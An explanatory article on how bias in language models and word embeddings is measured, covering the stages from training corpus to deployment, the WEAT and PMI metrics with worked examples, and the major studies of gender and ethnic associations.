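# What biased model outputs show about training data and about deployed systems

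## Two conclusions drawn from a biased output

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, called its training corpus, to predict which words are likely to come next. Models that produce pictures learn in a similar way from images with captions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do tools that summarise documents, draft letters or rank job applicants. These models tend to link groups of people with particular traits and roles, such as women with nursing, men with engineering, or a nationality with laziness. Researchers usually call these links biases.

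If a model continues the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" with "she", it has supplied a gender that the sentence left open. Models also do this with longer texts. In April 2025, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 640 short English texts and asked the models to rewrite each one, once as journalism and once as comedy. Where a text had no gendered pronoun, the models often added one, and the additions followed stereotype, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse and by default got a woman in love with a man. Even when the story opened with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes contrived the plot to make the nurse female.

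People who see outputs like these tend to conclude that the model learned from prejudiced text, that it treats people unfairly when in use, or both. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) draws the first conclusion. It reports how often 22 models wrote "he", "she" and "they" in sentences about 40 occupations, and attributes the pattern to "deep training-data biases". *BiasLab* (2026), which measures how models lean for or against propositions about work and hiring, is closer to the second. It argues that this lean is not a "laboratory artifact", because employers take advice from the same models and people follow the advice.

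Either conclusion can be right while the other is wrong. A training corpus may contain a lot of contempt for some group, and a company may still train and instruct its model so that it expresses none of that contempt to customers. A company may also start with unbiased text and still produce a service that wrongly rejects applicants.

### From the corpus to the person affected

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) complained that people blame "biased data" for so many different problems that the phrase no longer helps anyone fix them. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague sees that his program for predicting job candidates' suitability rates women lower, so he also collects more data on women, but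 nothing changes. His program learned from scores given by human assessors, and more scores of the same kind only repeat the fault.

A chatbot has more stages between data and consequences than a smile detector does. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists extra stages for generative systems, including pretraining and an adaptation stage that includes prompts and human feedback. A bias can enter, change or disappear at any stage, and the pronoun a chatbot uses for a nurse can help trace it from one stage to the next.

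Someone first has to decide which text to keep. Many corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's snapshots of the web. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2025) describes a cleaned version whose makers removed duplicates, computer code and sentences containing blocklisted offensive terms, which left 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. *Biases in Large Language Models* (Navigli, Conia and Ross, 2023) uses the term "data selection bias" for the systematic error that comes from such choices. Its standard example is Wikipedia, which most developers routinely include. About 87% of Wikipedia's editors are men, and it has far more articles on sport, music and places than on literature or economics.

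Filtering training data can increase or reduce a model's bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and counted how often it favoured the stereotyped one. Keeping only the tenth of the documents that an automatic quality filter ranked highest raised this rate by 3.70 percentage points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 with another.

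Pretraining comes next. It is the first and largest stage of training, and it adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model predicts the text in the corpus better. If "she" follows mentions of nurses more often than "he" does, giving "she" a higher probability improves the predictions. Pretraining produces a base model, which depends on more than the corpus. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models trained on the same corpus with the same settings. The models differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the chance elements of training. Their overall scores differed by at most 3.94 points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44.

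A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good replies. Often they also ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly, as Aalto University's *Large Language Models* explains. This could teach a model to write "they" for a nurse of unknown gender. It could also make the model's stories more alike, since people may prefer the familiar version. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which post-trained models gave less varied output than their base models. Some leanings become established only during post-training, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports of one preference in the open model OLMo 3.1.

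The company that builds a service on the model then writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) used 50 descriptions of demographic groups to tell six commercial models who their user was, putting the same wording either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models gave more biased descriptions of groups when the information was in the system prompt.

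The user's prompt matters at least as much. When the texts in Kotek and colleagues' experiment contained "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases, so if the user calls a nurse "he", the model usually does too. One word can also replace one association with another. In Rios-Sialer's experiment, stories that began with a male nurse contained more same-sex couples than stories that began with a female one.

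A model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate step picks one. Changing that step can change how often a word appears, even if the corpus and the model stay the same. Suppose that after "I asked the nurse a question, and" the probabilities are 0.7 for "she", 0.2 for "he" and 0.1 for "they". A program that samples from these probabilities writes "she" about 70% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely word writes it every time. Many services also let the operator set a "temperature" T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "she" becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 91%.

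The last link is what someone does with the answer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this link by itself in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people pick three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to construction manager, and simulated the AI's advice to control which group it favoured. With no advice, or with even-handed advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. A recruiter who ignored the advice would have stopped the bias there. Suresh and Guttag add that the chain forms a loop, because decisions like these change the world that the next round of data describes.

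### Four things that "bias" can mean

Writers on this subject use "bias" for at least four things, sometimes within one sentence.

The weakest is an association, a statistical link between a group and a trait, whatever its cause. Linguists use the word neutrally. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "coffee" and "cup", which are associated because coffee and cups are part of the same everyday event.

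An association may also accurately reflect an unequal world. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion, and note that Google changed its results to show more women. They use the term "historical bias" for cases where perfectly accurate data still lead to a result that people do not want. Whether the result is wrong is then a question of values, which collecting a better sample cannot settle.

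Prejudice in the corpus, by contrast, is text that expresses or presupposes an unfair view of a group. Unequal treatment concerns what people get. Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction between allocative harm, where a system withholds a loan or a job from members of a group, and representational harm, where it demeans them.

An association implies none of the other three, as some invented texts about nurses can show. The first comes from a hospital newsletter:

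> Daniel is a nurse on Ward 4, and he likes the night shift. Tom, another nurse, says he came for the team.

A corpus of such profiles would link "nurse" with "he", even if nine in ten of the hospital's nurses were women. The association is real and does not reflect the world. A letter to a newspaper might run:

> Stop assuming that the nurse is a "she". My brother is a nurse, and patients ask him when she will arrive.

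A program that counts words finds "nurse" close to "she" twice, in a text that objects to the stereotype. There is an association and no prejudice. An old staff handbook supplies the remaining case:

> Each nurse fills in her own timesheet. Men and women on the same grade receive the same pay.

The word "her" creates an association with women, but the rule treats everyone alike. A rule can also treat people unequally without that association. For example, a rule that bars from promotion anyone who has taken parental leave contains neither "nurse" nor "she".

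*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* shows how easily the meanings of "bias" can be confused. It cites a tendency to "mirror societal gender distributions" as a sign of "deep training-data biases". A reader may well take this as a charge of prejudice, although it describes a resemblance to the workforce.

### Putting a number on an association

Researchers who want to measure an association mostly rely on word embeddings or on counts of words that occur together.

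A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, arranged so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The simplest kind consists of counts. Jurafsky and Martin take every occurrence of a word in Wikipedia and count the words that appear up to four places to its left or right. Three of the columns look like this:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
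| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow in space. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. One multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … ) / (|v| |w|)

The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" score 0.018. Without the division, common words would seem similar to almost everything because their counts are large.

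Most embeddings in use are shorter, between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and a program learns them. The word2vec method starts with random lists, then shifts each word's list towards those of its neighbours in the text and away from those of words drawn at random. An association between "nurse" and women then appears as a higher cosine between "nurse" and "she" than between "nurse" and "he". The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares whole sets of words in this way. The individual numbers have no clear meaning. Two words can have similar lists without ever appearing in the same sentence, because they appear near similar words.

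Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, avoids that difficulty by looking only at words that do occur together. It measures how much more often they do so than chance predicts:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of passages that contain both words, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares that contain each.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 ten-word passages, "nurse" occurs in 1,000 passages, "she" in 40,000 and "he" in 80,000. If the words occurred independently, "nurse" would be expected to appear with "she" in 1,000 × 40,000 / 1,000,000 = 40 passages and with "he" in 80. The actual counts are 160 with "she" and 80 with "he". "Nurse" therefore appears with "she" four times as often as chance predicts, a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 2 in base-2 logarithms, and with "he" exactly as often as chance predicts, a PMI of 0. The raw counts show a ratio of only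 two to one, rather than four to one, because "he" is twice as common as "she" in this corpus.

The difference between the two PMIs gives a measure of gender association. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that it reduces to a simple comparison:

PMI(nurse, she) − PMI(nurse, he) = log [ p(nurse | she) / p(nurse | he) ]

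In the invented corpus, "nurse" occurs in 0.4% of the passages with "she" and 0.1% of those with "he", a ratio of 4. Their formula for the margin of error gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.1 to 5.2. They found a similar ratio in English Wikipedia as of August 2014, where "nurse" was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. For that measurement they used lists of female and male words instead of the two pronouns.

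The PMI would be the same whether the 160 passages in this example came from accurate staff records, romances, or letters like the one about the brother.

### Possible and operating bias

What a model can produce is similarly distinct from what people receive. A bias is possible if someone has gotten a model to show it on at least some inputs, and it is operating if it changes what real users or applicants get from a deployed system.

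One extreme case is an experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, first offered five ways to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", three with "she" and two with "he". The researchers then fixed one of the model's internal features, which they had labelled as awareness of gender bias, at five times its maximum. The model then said that people typically complete the sentence with a feminine pronoun, and gave only examples with "she" and "her". The researchers also made it write hateful tirades by forcing other features. They warned that this did not mean the model would say racist things "when operating normally".

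Kotek and colleagues' rewriting test is much closer to ordinary use because it needed only plain requests. It still shows a possible bias, since the researchers chose the requests and commissioned the texts. The bias would be operating if a male nurse asked a chatbot to liven up his staff profile and got back a paragraph about "her" work, and if such errors happened to male nurses more often than to their female colleagues. Establishing that would require knowing what people ask for and what the chatbot returns.

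A deployed system can also be biased when tests of its model find no bias. Neumann and colleagues point out that developers and the companies that deploy their models each add instructions that the others may not see, and that users see none of these instructions. Someone who tests the model without them is testing a different system from the one the public uses.

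## Association tests on word embeddings

A word embedding is much simpler than a chatbot. A program computes it from a corpus, without human feedback, a system prompt or a user. Its associations must therefore come from the text, from the way the program processes the text, or from chance. Researchers have used embeddings to study corpora too large for anyone to read.

The best-known study used a web corpus of 840 billion tokens, which would take about 6,400 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Even a patient reader might miss the pattern, because a single sentence that puts "he" near "engineer" is unremarkable, and the tendency appears only in the total over millions of such sentences.

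Counting word pairs instead of using embeddings can mislead, because people tend to mention what is unusual. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so counting these phrases would suggest that nurses are mostly men. In the embedding they studied, "nurse" was still closer to "female" than to "male", because an embedding draws on all the contexts in which a word appears. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, write that embeddings might reveal the associations of people whom psychologists can no longer test, such as past generations.

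The best argument for the method is that its scores, which are computed from text alone, often match outside data such as employment statistics and old opinion surveys. The scores therefore probably measure something real about the text.

Scores based on how often words occur together can also match occupation statistics. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) compared such scores with scores based on words having similar contexts. The co-occurrence scores matched US figures on women's share of occupations better in all three families of models. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), another version of the paper by Valentini and colleagues, found that PMI, a measure computed from co-occurrence counts, tracked such figures about as well as two kinds of embedding did. Both approaches also start from the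 same sentences. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which links "doctor" with "he" without specifying the doctor's gender.

### The human test and its copy

The usual test on embeddings is adapted from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychology test that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of a mental link between flowers and pleasantness. Other versions use the names of men and women, or names common among black and white Americans. Porshnev,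 Kiy and colleagues note in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* that researchers disagree about whether the test measures unconscious attitudes, and that some have found that people's scores vary too much between sittings.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Suppose X is "nurse" and "librarian", Y is "engineer" and "mechanic", A is "she" and "woman", and B is "he" and "man". Each target word w gets a score, which is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

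s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

With invented cosines, the scores come out as follows:

| | she | woman | he | man | score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| librarian | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| engineer | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| mechanic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 | −0.20 |

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y, here 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. To get an effect size, one takes the difference between the two average scores and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how widely they spread:

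d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In the example, the averages are 0.15 and −0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158, or about 1.90. The largest possible value of d is 2.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a result at least this large. It divides the four target words into two pairs in every possible way and recomputes the statistic each time. The six divisions give 0.60, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.60. Only the original division reaches 0.60, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Four words can never give a lower p-value, however clear the pattern. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, and with 25 there are more than 126 trillion, so longer lists can give very small p-values.

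The statistic d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of how large the gap between them is. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.90. It also depends only on how the scores differ from one another. Adding 0.20 to every score gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, so no occupation leans male any more, but d is still 1.90. Later mathematical work has found further weaknesses in the test.

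### Flowers, names and jobs

Caliskan and colleagues used an embedding that the makers of GloVe, a method for computing embeddings from co-occurrence counts, had already built from Common Crawl. It gave each of 2.2 million distinct tokens a list of 300 numbers. Taking a finished embedding and the word lists of published IATs left the researchers few choices that could have favoured their hypothesis. They then repeated the tests on an embedding that Google had made from about 100 billion tokens of news with the word2vec method. These are the effect sizes, with the human results beside them:

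| Association tested | People (IAT) | Common Crawl | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
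| Science male, arts female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

In Common Crawl, every association ran in the same direction as in people. In Google News, the age association disappeared and the one for African American names shrank by more than half. Caliskan and colleagues suspect the cause is the rarity of the names, since the news corpus is smaller and contains less evidence about each one.

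The human and machine columns are on different scales. An IAT effect size reflects variation between people, while a WEAT effect size reflects variation between words. The WEAT effect size of 1.81 for careers and families therefore does not mean that the web is more than twice as sexist as the people who took the IAT.

One comparison used a well-known field experiment instead of the IAT. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues tested the names from that experiment and found the European American ones closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. They present this as further evidence that implicit bias contributes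 to such hiring decisions, although the embedding itself made no hiring decision. In a 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan had assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation to interview.

The results from the longer word lists also have more than one possible explanation. The unpleasant words include "jail", "poverty" and "murder". Newspapers that reported sympathetically on the imprisonment of black Americans could bring African American names closer to those words, just as racist newspapers could.

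Caliskan and colleagues also scored 50 occupation words much as in the worked example, but divided each word's score by the spread of its own cosines. They compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line. For 50 names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jesse, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. The occupation result depends on some trimming, because the embedding covered only single words. The researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer", for example, and dropped occupations that they could not shorten in this way.

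By their own account, the same method picks up associations that are morally neutral, such as the one about insects, problematic ones about race or gender, and accurate ones, such as those about who works in which job. A WEAT score does not distinguish between them. Flowers scored 1.50 and European American names 1.41, and recognizing the second figure as more worrying requires knowledge of the society outside the corpus. The 2016 draft defined prejudice as harmful bias, "identifiable only by its negative consequences", and concluded that no purely algorithmic method could remove it. Bryson later titled one of her blog posts about the study "We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True". Narayanan, speaking to Princeton Engineering for *Biased bots*, suggested treating such biases as part of language and deciding explicitly which ones a machine may act on.

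### Gendered analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the same Google News embedding using analogies. Subtracting one word's list of numbers from another's gives a direction, and pairs of words with a similar relationship often have similar directions. The direction from "man" to "woman" is similar to the one from "king" to "queen". It is also similar to the one from "computer programmer" to "homemaker", which gave the paper its title.

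To search for such pairs systematically, the researchers kept 26,377 common words and phrases and looked for pairs x and y whose difference pointed the same way as the difference between "she" and "he":

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), provided that x and y are close together

The condition excludes pairs of unrelated words. Ten people in the United States then judged each of 150 pairs. At least five of them considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king" or "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer". At least five found a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including "nurse" and "surgeon", "sassy" and "snappy", and "softball" and "baseball".

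The judges considered about a fifth of the analogies stereotyped, a less dramatic result than the paper's title suggests. They rated pairs of words and never saw the news articles. The pair "softball" and "baseball" could come from accurate reports of women's softball and men's baseball. "Sassy" and "snappy" is harder to explain that way because it concerns how writers describe people. Later researchers also found faults in the analogy method itself.

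The test on single occupations is easier to interpret. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each occupation word lay towards "she" or "he" and compared this with how many of ten people called the occupation stereotypically female or male. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the words, was 0.51. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. The occupations were in a similar order in a GloVe embedding of web text, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings, so the pattern is not specific to one newspaper archive or one program.

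### A century of text and the census

If embeddings reflect the society that produced the text, their associations should change when society does. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, using nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, that other researchers had built from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They compared each occupation's distance from words for women with its distance from words for men, then checked the result against the US census.

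They first compared scores from the Google News embedding with employment in 2015. Women's share of an occupation accounted for 50% of the variation in the scores, a correlation of about 0.71. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 with a different set of occupations, corpus and formula. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports 0.57 for 62 occupations and British employment figures. The link holds in all three cases, but its strength depends heavily on the set-up.

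In the historical embeddings, the link was weaker but still significant in every decade, and the census accounted for as little as 12% of the variation. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average occupation moved closer to words for women as women's share of those occupations grew. In every decade, however, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men, so something besides the make-up of the workforce was affecting the scores.

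Garg and colleagues tested whether popular stereotypes could explain what the census figures did not. Stereotype ratings of occupations, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected, accounted for 66% of the variation in the Google News scores, compared with 45% for the census figures on the same occupations. After Garg and colleagues removed the part of each measure that the census could predict, what remained of the embedding scores correlated at 0.81 with what remained of the stereotype ratings. When people think of an occupation as more female than it is, the embedding tends to place it closer to words for women than the census would suggest. In the 2017 preprint, which put both predictors into one analysis, the ratings remained significant and the census figures did not.

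This is some of the best evidence that embeddings reflect more than the actual make-up of the workforce, but it does not show that the text is prejudiced. Raters and journalists may both be thinking of the nurses and engineers they read about, and people in the news are not a random sample of the workforce. The ratings also come from today's Americans, who grew up with the kind of text under study. Jiang (2025), who studies how occupations lose pay and status as more women enter them, similarly notes that an occupation's actual gender make-up can differ from its stereotype, so a change in one is not evidence of a change in the other. The study used more than 127 billion words of American English from 1900 to 2019, according to the American Sociological Association.

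Garg and colleagues had no census data for adjectives, so they used old surveys. In 1977 and 1990, psychologists had asked people which adjectives they associated with men and which with women. The embeddings for those decades matched the answers only loosely, and one survey accounted for about a tenth of the variation. For stereotypes of Chinese people, the researchers used surveys of Princeton students from 1933, 1951 and 1969. These accounted for 15% of the variation in the scores, and changes in the students' answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the changes in the embeddings.

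In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top hundred by 1990. An association with a word such as "barbaric" comes closer to showing prejudice than an association with an occupation, because it is hard to think of a neutral text that would link "barbaric" to a people's surnames.

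The method also has limits. Garg and colleagues identified ethnic groups by surname, so they had to leave out black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans. For Asian Americans, census figures accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in occupation scores. They caution that the books and newspapers of 1910 may not represent what most people thought then.

### Other methods, corpora and languages

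The comparisons so far assume that an embedding shows what is in its corpus. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) tested this in *Are We Consistently Biased?* by training embeddings on the same English Wikipedia text with several methods. The methods broadly agreed on flowers and insects and on careers and families, but not on African American names. With GloVe, the three tests of these names gave effect sizes of 1.16, 1.36 and 1.40, all significant. With CBOW, a form of word2vec, they gave −0.28, −0.35 and −0.36, and with fastText, which also uses parts of words, they gave −0.09, −0.17 and −0.18. None of the negative values differed significantly from zero.

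GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia associate African American names with unpleasantness, but CBOW embeddings trained on the same articles show no such association. For rare words such as these names, a single embedding is therefore weak evidence about a corpus, and agreement between methods should be a minimum requirement for any claim about the corpus.

Among embeddings trained with GloVe on different corpora, those trained on tweets surprisingly had the lowest effect sizes. Effect sizes for Common Crawl were mostly slightly higher than for Wikipedia. The association of male names with careers scored 1.9 in Common Crawl, 1.8 in Wikipedia and 1.2 in the tweets. The association of mathematics with men scored 1.1 in Common Crawl and 1.2 in Wikipedia, while the tweets showed no significant gender association for mathematics. These scores are weak evidence that tweets contain less prejudice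 than Wikipedia, because insults aimed at a group need not use any of the first names or school subjects on the test's word lists.

Lauscher and Glavaš also translated the lists and ran six of the tests on Wikipedia in seven languages. Some of the results, with asterisks for those that were not significant, were:

| Association tested | English | German | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
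| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | −0.88 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 1.72 |

The Turkish scores are a reason not to read the columns as national attitudes, although Lauscher and Glavaš do suggest that German texts may be less biased than others. Relative to the arts, science leans strongly towards men in Turkish and mathematics towards women, although the two tests should measure nearly the same thing. The score for instruments and weapons is also low, but Turkish speakers presumably do not like weapons more than other people do. Turkish Wikipedia is one of the two smallest in the study, which may make its embedding less reliable. The researchers also left first names untranslated, so the high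 Turkish score for careers and families describes how Turkish articles treat names such as Paul and Lisa.

A larger study averages out some of this noise by covering many more languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) applied similar gender tests to Wikipedia in 82 languages and Common Crawl in 75. The stereotyped associations were stronger in richer countries. If text simply recorded how far women are held back, the associations should be weaker there.

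### Embeddings and human test-takers

Caliskan and colleagues showed that embeddings and people have the same kinds of association. A harder test is whether embeddings can predict how strongly people will show each association. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) compared WEAT scores with the results of many human IATs. Porshnev and colleagues report that the correlation was 0.36, so the scores accounted for 13% of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.51 when Bhatia and Walasek added information about how positive or negative people find individual words. Much of the improved prediction therefore came from people's judgments rather than from the corpus. The text-based scores still matched IAT results better than they matched people's openly stated opinions.

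Porshnev and colleagues studied a single IAT, the one about gender and careers, in far more detail. They used the reaction times of 802,070 people in the United States and Britain who took it online between 2005 and 2021. For each pairing of a word with a category, such as "Rebecca" with "family", they calculated the average reaction time. They then tested whether the distance between the two words in a language model improved predictions of that time based on country, word frequency and word length. They tried 675 variants of 25 models, from simple word counts to 12 large language models made by Meta and Mistral.

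About 48% of the variants improved the prediction. The strongest correlation, 0.66, came from a version of Llama 2, a large model that Meta released in 2023. A small word2vec model trained on 200 million words of British television subtitles reached 0.60, so size added little. The subtitles also gave better results on average than a web corpus ten times as large.

These figures ignore the direction of the correlation. If stereotypes in the text explain people's speed, people should be quicker to pair words that are close together in a model. This held for most of the simpler models, but for GloVe and the large language models, people were slower on pairs that the models placed close together. Porshnev and colleagues suspect that personal names are part of the reason. People sort names faster than other words, and the large models also treat names differently. A model could then predict reaction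 times because it separates names such as "Rebecca" from words such as "business", regardless of what it associates with women.

Porshnev and colleagues nevertheless take the correlations as a sign that post-training has not fully removed bias from these models. That is hard to accept given the reversed direction. They also measured distances between lists of numbers stored inside the models, without having the models write anything, so the results are weak evidence about the answers a user would get.

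### From a score back to the text

In a smaller analysis, Garg and colleagues computed an embedding for each year of *The New York Times* from 1988 to 2005 and compared words for Islam and for Christianity with words such as "terror" and "bomb". The words for Islam were closer to the terrorism words throughout the period, and the gap grew after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. Because the source is known, the method is public, and the timing makes sense, it is reasonable to conclude that the newspaper wrote about Islam in contexts more like those of terrorism than it did about Christianity. As with the invented texts about nurses, the score alone does not show whether the articles were fair or hostile.

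The score also describes the newspaper as a whole. Caliskan and colleagues compare an embedding to a survey that gives only the average answer, without showing how the corpus's writers differ. A few prolific, hostile writers can produce the same average as a mild habit shared by everyone. The evidence supports a statement about groups in a particular body of text, such as "in this corpus, these names appear in contexts more like those of unpleasant words than the other names do". Finding out whether the corpus contains contempt, and whose, requires reading the sentences themselves.

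## How much of a measured association comes from the text

An association in an embedding can differ from the one in the text because the program that makes the embedding has to compress the associations between words. A full table of these associations would have a row and a column for every word, and each cell would hold the PMI of two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 222,144 words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so a table for those words would have about 49 billion cells.

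Skip-gram, a widely used form of word2vec, learns two lists of numbers for each word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of others. With 300 numbers in each list, that makes about 133 million numbers. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that training skip-gram amounts to fitting these lists to the PMI table:

w · c ≈ PMI(w, c) − log k

Here w is one word's own list, c is another word's neighbour list, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. k is the number of random words the program contrasts with each real neighbour. GloVe similarly fits a table of the logarithms of the counts. The lists are hundreds of times smaller than the table, so the fit cannot be exact. Researchers call the difference reconstruction error.

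Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) used this result in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* to work out how much of a gender association comes from the corpus and how much from the embedding method. They also concluded that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### Two faults in the WEAT

By their definition, a word is neutral between "he" and "she" if its cells for the two words hold the same value. In a perfect embedding, a neutral word has the same product with both. But the WEAT compares cosines, which divide each product by the lengths of the lists, and the length of a word's list depends on how common the word is. A neutral word therefore has equal cosines with "he" and "she" only if the two are equally common.

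Suppose that the lists for "door" and "curtain" both have length 3, while "he", the more common pronoun, has length 5 and "she" has length 4. With invented products, the scores come out as follows:

| | Product with "he" | Product with "she" | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 6 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| curtain | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Both words are neutral, but both lean towards "she", and "door" leans further.

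Ethayarajh and colleagues thought this often goes unnoticed for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. In Wikipedia, however, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million, and even "man" is nearly twice as common as "woman".

The same example shows the other fault. The effect size d is the difference between the two scores, 0.05, divided by their standard deviation. The standard deviation of two numbers is always half the difference between them, here 0.025, so d is 2, the largest possible value. With one word in each target set, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the scores.

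A researcher can then get almost any result by choosing the attribute words. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" in a real embedding:

| Attribute words | Test statistic | d | p-value | Result for "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |

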